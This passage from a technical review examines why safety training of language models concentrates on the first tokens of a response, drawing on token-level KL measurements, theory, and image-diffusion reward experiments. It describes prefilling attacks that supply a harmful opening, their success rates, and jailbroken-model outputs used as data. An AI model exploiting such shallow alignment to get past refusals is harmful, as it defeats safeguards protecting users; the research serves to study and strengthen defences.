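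They tested this with two older models, GPT-2 and T5, and found many such inputs in three of the seven datasets of a text-generation benchmark. Reinforcement learning barely improved the rewards on these inputs. SFT does not have this problem, because its loss compares the output with a good example instead of with the model's other attempts. On some datasets, reinforcement learning after SFT on 1% of the inputs reached 96% of the reward it reached after SFT on all of them.

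### Whether shallow training is optimal

Young also argues that shallow alignment is the optimal solution to the standard objective, so better optimization could not produce anything deeper. This is correct only beyond an exact horizon, where a change adds to the KL penalty without reducing harm.

The exact optimum of an objective with a KL penalty has a known form, which *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) derives. It is the base model with the probability of each whole response reweighted by the exponential of its reward. With harm as a negative reward, this is

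$$\pi^*(y) \propto \pi_{\text{base}}(y)\, e^{-\lambda\, \text{Harm}(y)}$$

Applied to the two-choice model with λ = 5, the formula gives a very different result from following the gradient of harm until q = 0.02:

| Model | q | r | Expected harm | KL divergence from base |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.70 | 0.95 | 0.665 | 0 |
| Gradient of harm, stopped at q = 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.93 | 0.019 | 1.09 |
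| Exact optimum for λ = 5 | 0.12 | 0.11 | 0.013 | 1.01 |

The optimum is less harmful and closer to the base model. It complies more often, but its continuations are usually harmless. When forced to comply, it produces harm 11% of the time instead of 93%. Setting the recovery penalty, a separate term that rewards a return to refusal, to zero in Young's own formula for positions before the horizon gives the same value of r.

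Changing the continuation adds little to the KL penalty because the penalty, like the expected harm, counts the continuation only when the model complies. The gradient at the continuation is small for the same reason. Enough training on the full objective would still reach the optimum in such a simple model, but in a real model compliance can become so rare that it never appears in the training samples, and learning at the continuation stops. Better optimization, or samples that start from compliant prefixes, could then make the model safer without any change to the harm score or the KL penalty.

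At the optimum, the continuation's KL divergence from the base model is 2.3 after compliance, compared with 0.75 at the opening. KL curves that drop immediately after a compliant opening therefore suggest that training stopped short of the optimum, at least where the response has not yet become harmful.

The same point applies to DPO, which shares this optimum in theory. *From r to Q* (2024) analyzes DPO token by token and shows that it can fit any reward function in its preference model. The objective doesn't prevent DPO from learning what to do late in a response, so if it fails to, the cause must be its training data or how training proceeds.

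### Near-certain tokens in SFT and DPO

Young's gradient formula assumes that the model trains on its own responses, but SFT and DPO use fixed examples. In the two-choice model, SFT on refusals sends a signal of size q to the opening and none to the continuation, because the examples never comply. DPO on pairs of a preferred refusal and a rejected harmful answer sends a signal to both the opening and the continuation, in the ratio 1 to 1−r. At r = 0.95 this ratio is 20 to 1, however rarely the model complies.

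*When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* studies the factor 1−r. In the paper, a base model has autoregressive consistency on a dataset if it becomes nearly certain of each next token once a response is under way. Formally, for every response and every ε > 0, there must be a position t_c after which the model gives each next token of that response a probability above 1−ε. For safety training, this must hold on both refusals and harmful answers.

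The proof starts with the softmax, the function that turns logits into probabilities. Its Jacobian, A, lists how each probability responds to each logit. If one token already has nearly all the probability, small changes to the logits make little difference:

$$\|A\|_F^2 \le 1 - p(y)^2 < 2\epsilon$$

Here p(y) is the probability of the expected token, and the subscript F means the square root of the sum of all squared entries. If the logits respond to the weights by at most C, a late token contributes less than

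$$\frac{C\sqrt{2\epsilon}}{1-\epsilon}$$

to the SFT gradient. For DPO, a similar bound holds for late tokens in both the preferred and the rejected response.

Each update could make the late predictions less certain, which would increase the training signal there. The main theorem therefore tracks ε from one update to the next. If the learning rate is low enough for the number of updates, the late predictions end up within a chosen tolerance of the base model's.

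Unlike Young's theorems, this argument also applies to prefixes that the model would never write, as long as the base model is nearly certain how they continue. It also implies a limit on spillover, because a change in the weights, whichever token caused it, can alter a probability only through A.

The paper tests its assumption that late tokens are nearly certain on 256 harmful instructions, each paired with a refusal and a harmful answer. It measures the probability that two base models, Llama-2-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, assign to each next token. This probability rose sharply after the first few positions, then leveled off at around 0.5, well short of 1. The paper calls this a "soft" version of its assumption, not literal confirmation.

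At ε = 0.5 the theorem gives no useful bound, because it limits the size of A to 1 and the size of a softmax Jacobian never exceeds 0.5. Direct calculation also shows that the SFT signal remains substantial, since at a probability of 0.5 the gradient on the correct token's logit is still half its maximum. A 300-token refusal would have hundreds of such terms after the opening, compared with a handful of terms in the opening itself. Each late token may still get less signal, but the theorem no longer shows that the opening dominates the total.

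An average of 0.5 could also come from a mixture of tokens, some nearly certain and others highly uncertain. Many of the uncertain ones probably concern wording, such as whether a refusal continues with "assist" or "help". SFT trains the model to copy the example's choice, which changes the weights without making a refusal more likely. Late tokens could therefore get a strong training signal that has little to do with safety. Alignment would still be shallow, but because the late choices barely affect harm, which is closer to Young's explanation.

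The theorem alone does not imply that only the first few tokens change, because the definition allows t_c to lie anywhere in the response, even at the end. The measured rise after the first few positions only loosely supports an early t_c.

The condition on the learning rate also limits how far the weights can move in total. If the logits at the opening are no more sensitive to the weights than those later on, training that keeps late predictions within 0.01 of the base model's can change the opening probabilities by at most about 0.07. Turning a model that usually complies into one that almost always refuses takes a far larger change, so the theorem is best read as describing light training.

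### The incomplete-learning account

An earlier explanation attributes the effect to position itself. In *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning*, Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) argue that gradients weaken as a response gets longer, which leaves safety training incomplete on the later tokens. They reason that early tokens have shorter chains of dependence, so less of their signal gets lost. They also argue that early tokens influence every later prediction, so the parameters behind them receive contributions from many terms of the loss, whereas a later token contributes only to its own term. They give no formal proof, and they define the size of the gradient at each position but do not report how it changes along a response.

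The first reason applies better to recurrent networks than to today's language models, which are transformers. In a transformer, the path from a prediction back to the weights passes through the same number of layers at every position, and each token can draw directly on any earlier one. So a 500-token response does not create a 500-step chain like the ones in the previous section.

The effect in the second reason is real, since losses on later tokens do send gradients through the network's computations at earlier ones. But these gradients train the earlier computations to support later predictions, which does not explain why the prediction of the first token should change most. The weights are also shared across positions, so early tokens have no parameters of their own.

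To find where learning is incomplete, Bach and colleagues counted "base-favored" tokens, which are more probable under the base model than under the tuned model. After harmful prompts with adversarial prefixes, they found about 45 at the first positions and 35 from position 15 onwards, compared with 30 and 25 for harmless prompts. Most were punctuation, formatting and common words.

These counts are difficult to interpret. Each model's token probabilities add up to one, so whenever two models differ, the base model must give some tokens a higher probability than the other model does, even if safety training was complete. The comparison also paired the Llama-3.1-8B base model with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, from an earlier release, so some differences may be unrelated to safety training.

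In a second, more informative experiment, the researchers lowered the logits of base-favored tokens at each step, in proportion to how strongly the base model preferred them. This exaggerates the differences between the two models. On Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, it cut the success rate of attacks that supply the first four tokens from 47.5% to 0.2%. The tuned model must therefore have kept some tendency towards safety after those four tokens, though one too weak to take effect without help. This suggests that the differences left after the opening are relevant to harm. The result shows that low divergence after the opening can still include useful differences, but it does not refute Young's prediction, since four tokens seldom take a response past its harm horizon.

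### Telling the explanations apart

All three explanations lead to the same expectation for an ordinary safety-trained chatbot. The first few tokens decide whether it refuses, what follows is fairly predictable, and the later predictions stay close to the base model's. In such a model, the opening is at once the earliest part of the response, the most uncertain and the most important for harm. To separate the explanations, researchers need cases where these properties come apart:

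| Explanation | A token gets little signal when | If the decision to refuse comes later | If a late token is uncertain but affects only wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm information | it barely changes expected harm | the signal moves with the decision | no signal on average |
| Autoregressive consistency | the base model is nearly certain of it | the signal moves too, if the decision is uncertain | a signal remains |
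| Incomplete learning | it comes late in the response | the signal at the decision gets weaker | the signal is weak |

*ShallowDefend* (2026) trains a model to assess the request, then commit to a decision and only then reply, so the decision comes later in the text. The divergence between the trained and untrained models spread across the assessment, peaked around the decision rather than at the first tokens, and then faded. This pattern is hard to explain by position alone and fits the other two explanations better. However, the test is not clean, because an untrained model would not normally write such an assessment, so learning the new format could also raise the divergence there.

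The same experiment shows why a fading curve should be read with care. When the researchers overwrote the decision, the reply became safer or less safe to match, as expected if the reply mostly follows from the decision. But they also found that training had made the reply itself more robust, even though the two models' predictions converged after the decision.

The wording case in the table would separate harm information from autoregressive consistency, but the answer may depend on the training method. Young's result averages over the model's own samples, so the effects of harmless word choices cancel out, but in SFT they do not, because the example always contains one particular word. Both theorems can therefore be right, each for its own kind of training, and a chatbot trained with SFT and then RLHF would show a mixture of the two.

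## Image-generation experiments that choose which steps the reward reaches

Researchers training an image model can choose in advance which generation steps the reward reaches by placing a stop-gradient, whereas with a chatbot they have to work out afterwards which tokens the training signal reached. They can then see which features of the pictures change. If a feature improves only when the reward reaches the early steps, the improvement depends on where the stop-gradient is placed. If it improves even when the reward reaches only the late steps, either the late steps can produce the improvement by themselves or training has also changed the early steps, because all steps share the same weights. Researchers can distinguish these two explanations by generating images with the tuned weights switched on for only some of the steps.

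### When an image's layout settles

The three models that Yu and Lu measured had largely settled their layouts after roughly 10 to 20% of denoising. Yu and Lu based this finding on scores from CLIP, a network that rates how well a picture matches a text. They took the measurements before any tuning, so the results show when a layout normally settles, but not how late a tuned model could still change it.

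Prabhudesai and colleagues found a similar difference between early and late steps in a Stable Diffusion model trained with AlignProp. When they switched off the LoRA matrices for ten steps at a time, they found that the early steps contributed mostly to what the picture showed and the late steps to its fine detail. They based this on sample images, not scores.

If composition settles early, training the early steps should improve it most. Yu and Lu's method applies its training signal only to those steps. On GenEval 2, a benchmark that checks the objects, counts and positions in a prompt one by one, the method raised FLUX.2-dev's score from 83.2 to 86.0 and Qwen-Image-2512's from 78.0 to 80.8. However, Yu and Lu did not train a model through late steps for comparison, so these gains don't show that training the early steps was necessary.

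Their results are more informative about the choice of reward. Training the steps that set the layout does little for composition unless the reward measures composition. When Flow-GRPO, an established reinforcement learning method, trained the same early steps of FLUX.2-dev, an aesthetic reward lowered the GenEval 2 score to 81.9, while a reward based on the benchmark's own checks raised it to 84.5.

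### Style and preference scores

In the best-known experiment that limits the reward to late steps, Clark and colleagues (2023) tuned Stable Diffusion 1.4 with DRaFT, their method of backpropagating the reward through only the last K of 50 steps. The reward was HPSv2, a network trained on people's choices between pairs of images, and each run lasted 10,000 updates.

| Steps the reward reached | HPSv2 score |
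|---|---|
| None (base model) | 0.270 |
| Last step | 0.347 |
| Last 5 | 0.350 |
| Last 10 | 0.343 |
| Last 30 | 0.312 |
| All 50 | 0.303 |

Training through the last step alone gained more than twice as much as training through the whole chain, and each update took less computation. DRaFT-LV, a variant that also reaches only the last step but averages its gradient over extra noisy copies of the finished image, scored highest, at 0.354. A model can therefore learn much of what HPSv2 rewards without any signal at the early steps.

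The early steps may still have been useful. Gradients through the long chains exploded, and when Clark and colleagues capped their size very tightly, training through all 50 steps improved substantially. They also found that beyond K = 30, the gradient was almost at right angles to the last-step gradient, so most of it came from the earlier steps. The angle alone can't show whether those steps contributed useful information or mostly noise.

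Prabhudesai and colleagues got the opposite order from a similar experiment, which also used HPSv2 but reported scores on a scale ten times larger. After 100 epochs, their model scored 2.91 with K = 1, 3.14 with K = 10, and 3.30 when K varied at random up to 50. Clark and colleagues' K = 1 model reached the equivalent of 3.47, though on different prompts, so leaving out the early steps is unlikely to be what held Prabhudesai and colleagues' K = 1 model at 2.91. For this kind of reward, the length of training and the optimizer settings seem to matter at least as much as how many steps the reward reaches.

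### Mirror symmetry

Mirror symmetry is a harder test for late steps because it links pixels on opposite sides of the picture. Wu and colleagues trained Stable Diffusion 1.5 in 2024 to minimize

$$\frac{\lVert I - \mathrm{flip}(I) \rVert_1}{\mathrm{std}(I)}$$

where I is the image and flip(I) is its mirror image. The numerator adds up the differences between the two. Dividing by the standard deviation of the pixel values stops the model from succeeding with a blank picture. A CLIP term in the reward kept the images tied to their prompts.

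Wu and colleagues compared their own method, DRTune, with five alternatives on this objective and six others. Two of the alternatives were versions of ReFL, a 2023 method that trains through one randomly chosen step near the end and judges the finished image that the model predicts from there. Each method had two hours on four A100 GPUs for each objective. The table gives four of the seven results:

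| Method | Steps the reward reached in one update | Asymmetry (lower is better) | Book detection (lower is better) | HPS v2.1 (higher is better) | PickScore (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DRaFT-LV | Last step | 0.765 | 0.1024 | 39.0 | 0.248 |
| ReFL-10 | One of the last 10 | 0.751 | 0.0029 | 39.2 | 0.249 |
| ReFL-20 | One of the last 20 | 0.733 | 0.0021 | 39.4 | 0.249 |
| DRaFT-10 | Last 10 | 0.725 | 0.0050 | 37.6 | 0.246 |
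| AlignProp | A random number of final steps, up to 50 | 0.784 | 0.9266 | 34.0 | 0.230 |
| DRTune | Five, evenly spaced | 0.055 | 0.0001 | 40.6 | 0.249 |

DRTune's asymmetry was less than a tenth of any other method's, but it barely beat the two ReFL versions on HPS v2.1 and PickScore, which both predict human preferences. This uneven lead suggests that improving mirror symmetry requires the reward to reach the early steps, while improving preference scores mostly does not. If DRTune were simply the better optimizer, its lead should have been more even.

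The comparison is limited because each method had only two hours of computing, which was not enough for all of them to converge. AlignProp suffered most because its updates are slow, and it did worst on all seven objectives. One of these was removing books from images, which Prabhudesai and colleagues had achieved with AlignProp in their own experiments. So although AlignProp trained some early steps, its failure on symmetry is not evidence about the effect of training them. DRaFT-10 was also slow, and reached an aesthetic score of 8.3 while the ReFL versions reached 9.6 and 9.9.

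The ReFL versions make the best comparison. They came close to DRTune on most of the other objectives, so a general lack of training does not explain their failure on symmetry. Like DRTune, they score a predicted image instead of running the chain to its end. But besides reaching earlier steps, DRTune trains five steps per update and blocks the gradient through the network's input. Wu and colleagues did not report a version of DRTune restricted to late steps, which would have isolated the effect of cutting off the early ones. They also gave no asymmetry score for the untuned model, so it is unclear whether the other methods improved symmetry at all.

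### Objects and textures

Clark and colleagues used DRaFT to make large changes to the content of images. They removed people from pictures of a farmers' market and added strawberries to bowls of fruit. They also used a classifier of unsafe images as the reward, after which the prompt "swimsuit" produced swimsuits laid flat instead of mostly people wearing them. Objects normally appear early in denoising, so one might expect these changes to require a reward that reaches the early steps. Clark and colleagues did not report K, the number of final steps the reward reaches, for any of the three experiments, so the reward may have reached the early steps.

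In Wu and colleagues' test with books, we do know which steps the reward signal reached. The prompts asked for an object "and books", and the reward penalized the most confident detection of a book in the image. DRaFT-10 lowered this confidence to 0.005 and ReFL-10 lowered it to 0.003, although neither sent any signal through the first 40 steps. DRaFT-LV, which sent a signal through only the last step, lowered it to 0.10. A signal confined to late steps was evidently enough to keep the detector from finding books with high confidence.

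The training may not have removed the books. Late steps could have altered their surfaces until the detector no longer recognized them, and a detection score can't distinguish this from removal. A result from Clark and colleagues' largest training run is less open to this objection. They trained Stable Diffusion on a mixture of preference and aesthetic rewards using DRaFT-LV, which passes the reward gradient through the last step only. The base model drew "a raccoon washing dishes" correctly less than half the time, and the tuned model almost always did. This is a single prompt, but the content of the picture clearly changed.

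Clark and colleagues also trained a model to fool an image classifier. The prompt asked for a bear, a dog or a mouse, and the reward was higher when the classifier labeled the picture a cat. The animals took on cat-like textures but mostly kept their shapes. Clark and colleagues attribute this to the classifier, which relies heavily on texture. If new fur is enough to earn the reward, the signal creates no pressure to change the animal's shape, whichever steps it reaches. A late cut could produce the same result by letting training change an animal's texture but not its shape. Here too, however, they gave no value of K, so the result is not clear evidence of a late cut.

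### Positions, counts and motion in newer models

Liang and colleagues compared early and late training in FLUX.1-dev, a more recent flow matching model. They trained it with 25 denoising steps on prompts about composition, using HPSv2.1 as the reward, and tested it on the original GenEval. A rule-based program checks each GenEval image, so the scores are percentages of correct images.

| Method | Steps the reward could reach | Two objects | Counting | Position |
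|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untuned model | None | 86.6 | 66.9 | 19.5 |
| DRaFT-LV | Last step | 92.4 | 74.1 | 24.0 |
| ReFL | One of the last 11 | 92.7 | 69.1 | 26.8 |
| LeapAlign | Any two | 96.5 | 72.5 | 30.3 |

LeapAlign, the paper's own method, can train every step and had the best position score. But ReFL achieved about two-thirds of LeapAlign's gain without any reward signal in the first 14 steps, and DRaFT-LV achieved about two-fifths. These results are hard to reconcile with Liang and colleagues' observation that training only the late steps left layouts mostly unchanged.

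Some of the gain in the position score could come from objects becoming easier to recognize, because an image also fails the position test if one of its two objects is missing. But the share of images with both objects rose by only about 7% in the two-object test. The same increase on the position prompts would raise the position score from 19.5 to about 21, which leaves most of the gain unexplained.

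Chance may explain some of the rest. The position test uses 400 images, which gives each score a standard error of at least two points. DRaFT-LV's gain of 4.5 points and LeapAlign's lead of 3.5 points over ReFL could both be luck. ReFL's gain of more than seven points is less likely to be luck, so late-only training probably improved the arrangement of objects somewhat. LeapAlign has a clearer advantage in attribute binding, which tests whether each object gets the right color. It scored 66.0 on that test, compared with 57.0 for ReFL and 45.3 for the untuned model.

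Comparisons between methods change several things at once, so Liang and colleagues also ran LeapAlign with its two steps drawn only from the later half of denoising. This version scored lower on GenEval than the one that drew steps from the whole chain, and its sample images followed their prompts less closely. Only the range of steps changed, so this is the most direct evidence that a reward signal at the early steps improves composition.

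However, training the early steps may still barely improve object positions. MixGRPO, a reinforcement learning method that can also train those steps, scored 24.3 on position, below ReFL. This may be partly because the reward, HPSv2.1, measures general preference rather than whether one object is to the left of another.

Training the early steps again made little difference to preference scores. In a separate run on general prompts, the untuned model scored 0.308 on HPSv2.1. ReFL and DRaFT-LV raised this to 0.385 and 0.386, while DRTune, which does train early steps, raised it to 0.388. LeapAlign scored clearly higher, at 0.409, but since DRTune also trains early steps, LeapAlign's advantage over it must come from something else.

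The video experiments in *Diffusion-DRF* took their reward from a frozen vision-language model, which can answer questions about images and video. It checked each clip for its match to the prompt, its physics and its visual quality. Training through the last four steps raised the overall score by 2.39 points, from 52.99 for the untuned model. Training through the last step alone raised it by only 0.17 points, less than the variation of about 0.26 between runs. In DRaFT, by contrast, the last step was enough for nearly all of the gain in preference score, although the two papers used different models as well as different rewards.

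The last four of 25 steps also cover more of the process than their number suggests. The video model's scheduler has a "shift" setting of 5, which spends more of the steps at high noise. Under the standard formula for this setting, a noise level s on an evenly spaced scale becomes

$$\frac{5s}{1+4s}$$

Four steps before the end, s = 0.16 and the actual noise level is 0.49. With K = 4, the trained part of the chain therefore begins when the video is still almost half noise, well within the stage at which content can still change. With K = 1, it begins at a noise level of 0.17. The same value of K can cover very different stages of denoising in different models.

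With K = 4, the score for camera motion rose from 20.7 to 24.7 and the score for plausible movement from 37.4 to 40.2. When sixteen people compared how well clips matched the prompt, they preferred the tuned model in 29% of cases and the untuned one in 17%. Content and motion therefore improved without any reward signal in the first 21 steps, though viewers called the other 54% of comparisons ties.

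### Training the last step changed the whole chain

Clark and colleagues' partial-sampling test shows that, at least for their reward, late-only training did not achieve these gains entirely through the late steps. As described earlier, they switched the LoRA matrices on for only part of the chain. The images changed substantially only when the matrices were active for at least the last 10 to 20 steps, so most of the visible effect came from steps that had received no training signal.

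A simple calculation shows how this could happen. Suppose that tuning adds the same small shift u to the predicted velocity at each of 50 equal steps in a flow matching model. If the network does not react to the changed image, activating the tuned weights for the last M steps moves the finished image by

$$\frac{M}{50}\,u$$

This is 4% of the full effect for M = 2 and 40% for M = 20. Stable Diffusion 1.4 is not a flow matching model, and its actual shifts will vary from step to step, but the calculation fits what Clark and colleagues saw. Training at the last step teaches the network a small adjustment, and because every step uses the same weights, a similar adjustment is then applied dozens of times.

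The partial-sampling test is the strongest evidence that fine-tuning can change a step that receives no reward signal. The evidence is limited, because Clark and colleagues judged the images by eye and did not repeat the test on an objective such as mirror symmetry. Their experiment shows that this spillover can change an image's look, but not how far it can rearrange the image's contents.

### Which properties followed the cut

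Mirror symmetry depended most clearly on a reward signal at the early steps. Color, detail and general appeal did not depend on that signal, since training through the last step could produce most of the gain. The presence of an object did not seem to depend on it either, based on the raccoon result and, less certainly, the books result. The arrangement of several objects depended on it partly, since late-only training improved the arrangement and early training improved it further.

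A plausible reason for the difference is that some goals, such as a richer color or a missing book, call for much the same adjustment whether the image is noisy or nearly clean. An adjustment learned at the last step therefore also helps when the shared weights apply it earlier. Mirror symmetry requires repainting one half of a nearly finished picture to match the other, but choosing a symmetric arrangement when the picture is still noisy. Learning to repaint does little to help the network choose the arrangement.

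Nobody has tested this explanation directly. A direct test would require training one method on symmetry twice, once through late steps only and once through early steps only, until each run stops improving, and then switching on the tuned weights for different parts of the chain. Training that long matters because the effect of limiting which steps the reward reaches may weaken over time. Clark and colleagues found that their methods eventually collapsed to very similar high-reward images. They did not say whether this happened at every K, but if it also happened with K = 1, enough training through the last step can change even the layout.

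## Comparing models before and after safety training, token by token

To find where safety training changed a language model, researchers run the base and tuned models over the same text and plot the per-token KL divergence against position. Because the text is fixed, a difference at token 40 means that the models assign different probabilities to what follows the same 39 tokens, not just that their responses began differently.

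KL(tuned‖base) weights each token by its probability under the tuned model, so it responds more to a new opening that the base model rarely used than to the loss of a common harmful continuation. When the tuned model is nearly certain of a token, the divergence is roughly log(1/p), where p is the token's probability under the base model. If training makes "I" almost certain as the first word and the base model gave it 5%, the divergence there is about 3.0. If the base model instead gives half its probability to a harmful next word, and training eliminates that word and scales up the alternatives, the divergence is only 0.7.

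### Refusal openings in Llama-2 and Gemma

Qi and colleagues first made this measurement in 2024. They took 330 harmful requests from the HEx-PHI benchmark, which covers 11 kinds of misuse, and had a jailbroken version of GPT-3.5-Turbo write a harmful answer to each. They then ran Llama-2-7B and its chat version, and Gemma-7B and its tuned version, over these answers. In both pairs, the divergence between the models was much higher at the first few tokens than at later ones.

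The tuned models also opened their own answers in nearly fixed ways. On the same benchmark, Llama-2-7B-Chat began with "I cannot" or "I apologize" 96.1% of the time, and the tuned Gemma began with "I am unable" 96.7% of the time. To find out how much these openings matter, Qi and colleagues supplied them to the base models, which had received no safety training, and let the models continue. GPT-4 judged the results:

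| Opening supplied to the base model | Harmful answers, Llama-2-7B (%) | Harmful answers, Gemma-7B (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 68.6 | 85.4 |
| "I apologize" | 14.4 | 14.1 |
| "I am unable" | 8.1 | 3.9 |
| "I apologize, but I cannot" | 2.1 | 1.0 |

The tuned Gemma gave harmful answers 2.1% of the time with no supplied opening, so a five-word opening was enough to make the base Gemma at least as safe as the tuned one on ordinary requests.

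This shows that changing the opening would be sufficient, but it doesn't rule out other changes from training. Given the same openings, the tuned models never produced a harmful answer, so they complete a refusal more reliably than the base models do. The extra reliability may still come from the next few tokens. "I apologize" can continue with "for the delay, here are the steps", but a continuation like that is much less likely after "I apologize, but I cannot".

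Qi and colleagues describe the curve as evidence that safety training uses most of its KL "budget" on the first few tokens. But a missing training signal better explains why the curve is low on these harmful answers, because the RLHF penalty gives almost no weight to text that the tuned model almost never writes.

### Measurements on newer models

Bach and colleagues found a similar but less extreme drop after the opening in Llama-3.1-8B. On harmful requests, the divergence was about 1.8 at early positions and about 0.5 later. The later tokens could still account for most of the total divergence because there are more of them. If the first five tokens averaged 1.8 and the next 95 averaged 0.5, the first five would contribute 9 and the rest 47.5, which is over 80% of the total.

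In their experiment that penalized tokens the base model favored, the curve rose to about 10 early in the response and 6 later. The fall in successful attacks is the evidence of better safety. The higher curve is not, because the penalty automatically widens the gap between the models.

An early peak also appears outside safety training. *Shallow Preference Signals* (Qi, Qiu and colleagues, 2025), by a different team, compared a DPO-trained Llama-3-8B model with the SFT model it started from. On 1,000 instructions from two general-purpose datasets, the divergence was again highest at the start and declined over the next few hundred tokens. Llama-2-7B-Chat had learned to hold a conversation as well as to refuse, so some of its early divergence from the base model probably reflects the different ways a chatbot and a raw text predictor begin any reply.

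Training for reasoning produces a more scattered pattern. The Qwen Pilot Team at Alibaba, in *Sparse but Critical* (2026), compared Qwen2.5-32B with versions trained by reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. Both models read solutions that the trained version had written to competition mathematics problems. The team used Jensen–Shannon divergence, which compares each model with the average of the two:

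$$D_{\mathrm{JS}}(P, Q) = \tfrac{1}{2} D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P \,\|\, M) + \tfrac{1}{2} D_{\mathrm{KL}}(Q \,\|\, M), \qquad M = \tfrac{1}{2}(P + Q)$$

Unlike KL divergence, this measure treats both models alike and never exceeds log 2, or about 0.69, so a few extreme tokens cannot dominate the average. More than 83% of positions showed almost no divergence after training with one algorithm, and more than 98% after training with a more conservative one. The average was highest at the start of the response, fell through the middle and rose slightly at the end, where the model formats its answer and stops. In individual responses, however, high values appeared at scattered points throughout, so the average may not show a late token where the models disagree sharply.

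The Qwen team also tested whether those scattered differences mattered. As the base model wrote, they replaced a small fraction of its tokens with the trained model's choices, and its accuracy gradually rose to the trained model's level. When they put a similarly small number of the base model's choices into the trained model's solutions, accuracy fell to the base level. The gain therefore came from the few changed tokens, including tokens well after the opening.

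By contrast, SFT on the same base model produced higher divergence across the whole response, though it was still highest near the start. This is the clearest measurement of widespread change in later tokens, and it fits the earlier point that SFT makes a model copy the example's wording even where the wording is unimportant. None of these runs trained the model to refuse harmful requests, so they show that fine-tuning can change later tokens, but not that safety training usually does.

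### Preference data cut short

If people's preferences between two responses depend mostly on how the responses begin, training on the beginnings alone should work nearly as well as training on full responses. Qi, Qiu and colleagues tested this by discarding the end of every preferred and rejected response. They trained reward models based on a 2-billion-parameter Gemma on four datasets and scored them on RewardBench, which tests whether a reward model ranks the better response higher. They also trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with DPO on one of the datasets, Skywork, and measured how often a GPT-4o judge preferred the model's answers to a standard baseline's, after correcting for length.

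| Share of each response kept | Reward model: Skywork | Reward model: UltraFeedback | Reward model: RLHFlow | Reward model: SHP | DPO model: win rate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 75.9 | 73.9 | 66.0 | 70.1 | 24.90 |
| 50% | 75.9 | 73.3 | 72.2 | 70.6 | 25.19 |
| 40% | 76.4 | 71.9 | 69.7 | 69.9 | 24.85 |
| 33% | 70.0 | 70.2 | 62.4 | 68.8 | 23.51 |
| 25% | 69.9 | 63.6 | 55.6 | 67.1 | 21.13 |

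Dropping the second half of each response did little or no damage. The Llama model's win rate before DPO was 21.45%, so training on the first half preserved the whole gain, while training on the first quarter lost it. Scores fell least for the SHP dataset, which contains human-written responses, so the pattern is not just a quirk of text written by language models.

The apparent improvement on RLHFlow deserves less weight because it came almost entirely from RewardBench's reasoning category, where the score rose from 59.8 to 83.7 when the researchers kept half of each response. Scores in the other three categories changed by less than three points. Keeping only a quarter of each response lowered the safety score by about two points on Skywork and about seven on both UltraFeedback and RLHFlow.

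Half of a 400-token response is 200 tokens, far more than the few tokens in Qi and colleagues' study of refusals. A refusal is often recognizable from its first words, but judging whether an explanation is helpful or correct usually requires more text. Preferences in general seem to depend more on the first half of a response than on the second, but not on the opening alone.

DPO training on only the first half of each response sends no signal through the second half, yet the full answers were as good as before. Either the second half needed no change, or training on the first half changed the shared weights in a way that also improved the second. A second experiment favors the first explanation. The researchers let the DPO model write the first t tokens and the reference model write the rest, so changes in the weights could not directly affect the later text. For a given divergence from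 the reference model, this earned a higher reward than blending the two models at every token. The reference model could evidently continue a good opening well.

### How much of tuning is a change of style

In 2023, before these measurements, Zhou and colleagues proposed the superficial alignment hypothesis, which holds that a model learns nearly all its knowledge and abilities in pretraining, and that later training teaches it which format to use with people. Their main evidence was that 1,000 examples were enough to turn a base model into a capable assistant. Critics replied that performance on many tasks keeps improving with much more fine-tuning.

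Chen, Perin and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment*, tried to measure how far the hypothesis holds. A language model's transformer layers turn the text so far into a list of numbers, which a final output layer turns into a score for every possible next token. Chen and colleagues froze a base model's transformer layers and trained only an addition to its output layer to match the tuned model's predictions as closely as possible. They call whatever the base model gains this way superficial knowledge, because the transformer layers still process the text as before and only the choice of token changes.

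The table gives results for the base model, the base model with the new output layer, and the fully tuned model, in that order:

| Model | Harmful answers (%) | Math accuracy (%) | Truthful and informative answers (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 66 / 0 / 0 | 3.7 / 14.0 / 23.0 | 34 / 66 / 68 |
| Llama-2-13B | 80 / 0 / 0 | 6.6 / 22.6 / 32.4 | 23 / 55 / 71 |
| Mistral-7B | 92 / 12 / 6 | 22.4 / 27.7 / 44.0 | 33 / 64 / 75 |
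| Qwen-3B | 29 / 0 / 0 | 63.8 / 67.0 / 72.3 | 40 / 65 / 74 |

In the two Llama models, the new output layer reproduced all of the safety gain, 78% of the truthfulness gain, and 58% of the mathematics gain. It reproduced less of the mathematics gain in the other models, about 25% in Mistral and 38% in Qwen.

In Chen and colleagues' examples, the new output layer gave the base model the tuned model's style but not the ability to combine information correctly. One problem asked for the total cost of three orders of pastries. The base model opened with "To find the total cost" and worked in steps. It priced each order correctly but then added $204, $160 and $330 to get $894 instead of $694. In another problem, a runner did three sprints three times a week, and the model set the answer out neatly but counted only three sprints instead of nine.

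The divergence by position supports this account. Across 100 test responses, the base and tuned models differed most over roughly the first ten tokens. The new output layer removed nearly all of the difference there, but a smaller share of it at later positions. Late changes in a tuned model can therefore be small but hard to imitate, because they depend on how the model processes the text.

Even a "superficial" correction to the output layer has to distinguish harmful prompts from harmless ones to refuse the right requests. Because the other layers are frozen, the information for this must already be present in the base model's processing. Chen and colleagues also trained a version of the correction that used only the 7B model's token scores, then applied it to the 13B model. Harmful answers fell from 80% to zero there too. The ability to recognize a harmful request apparently came from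 pretraining, and a simple correction linked it to refusal.

The safety test used ordinary harmful requests, and a model passes it by refusing at the start of its response. One would therefore expect a change to the opening to produce the entire measured safety gain. The result does not show how the corrected model would behave after a harmful opening.

Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, offer a definition that does not depend on separating style from knowledge. They measure the complexity of a task T at a performance level δ by the shortest program that reaches it with access to the model's weights θ:

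$$C(T_\delta \mid \theta) = \min_P \left\{ \mathrm{len}(P) : \mathrm{score}_T(P_\theta) \ge \delta \right\}$$

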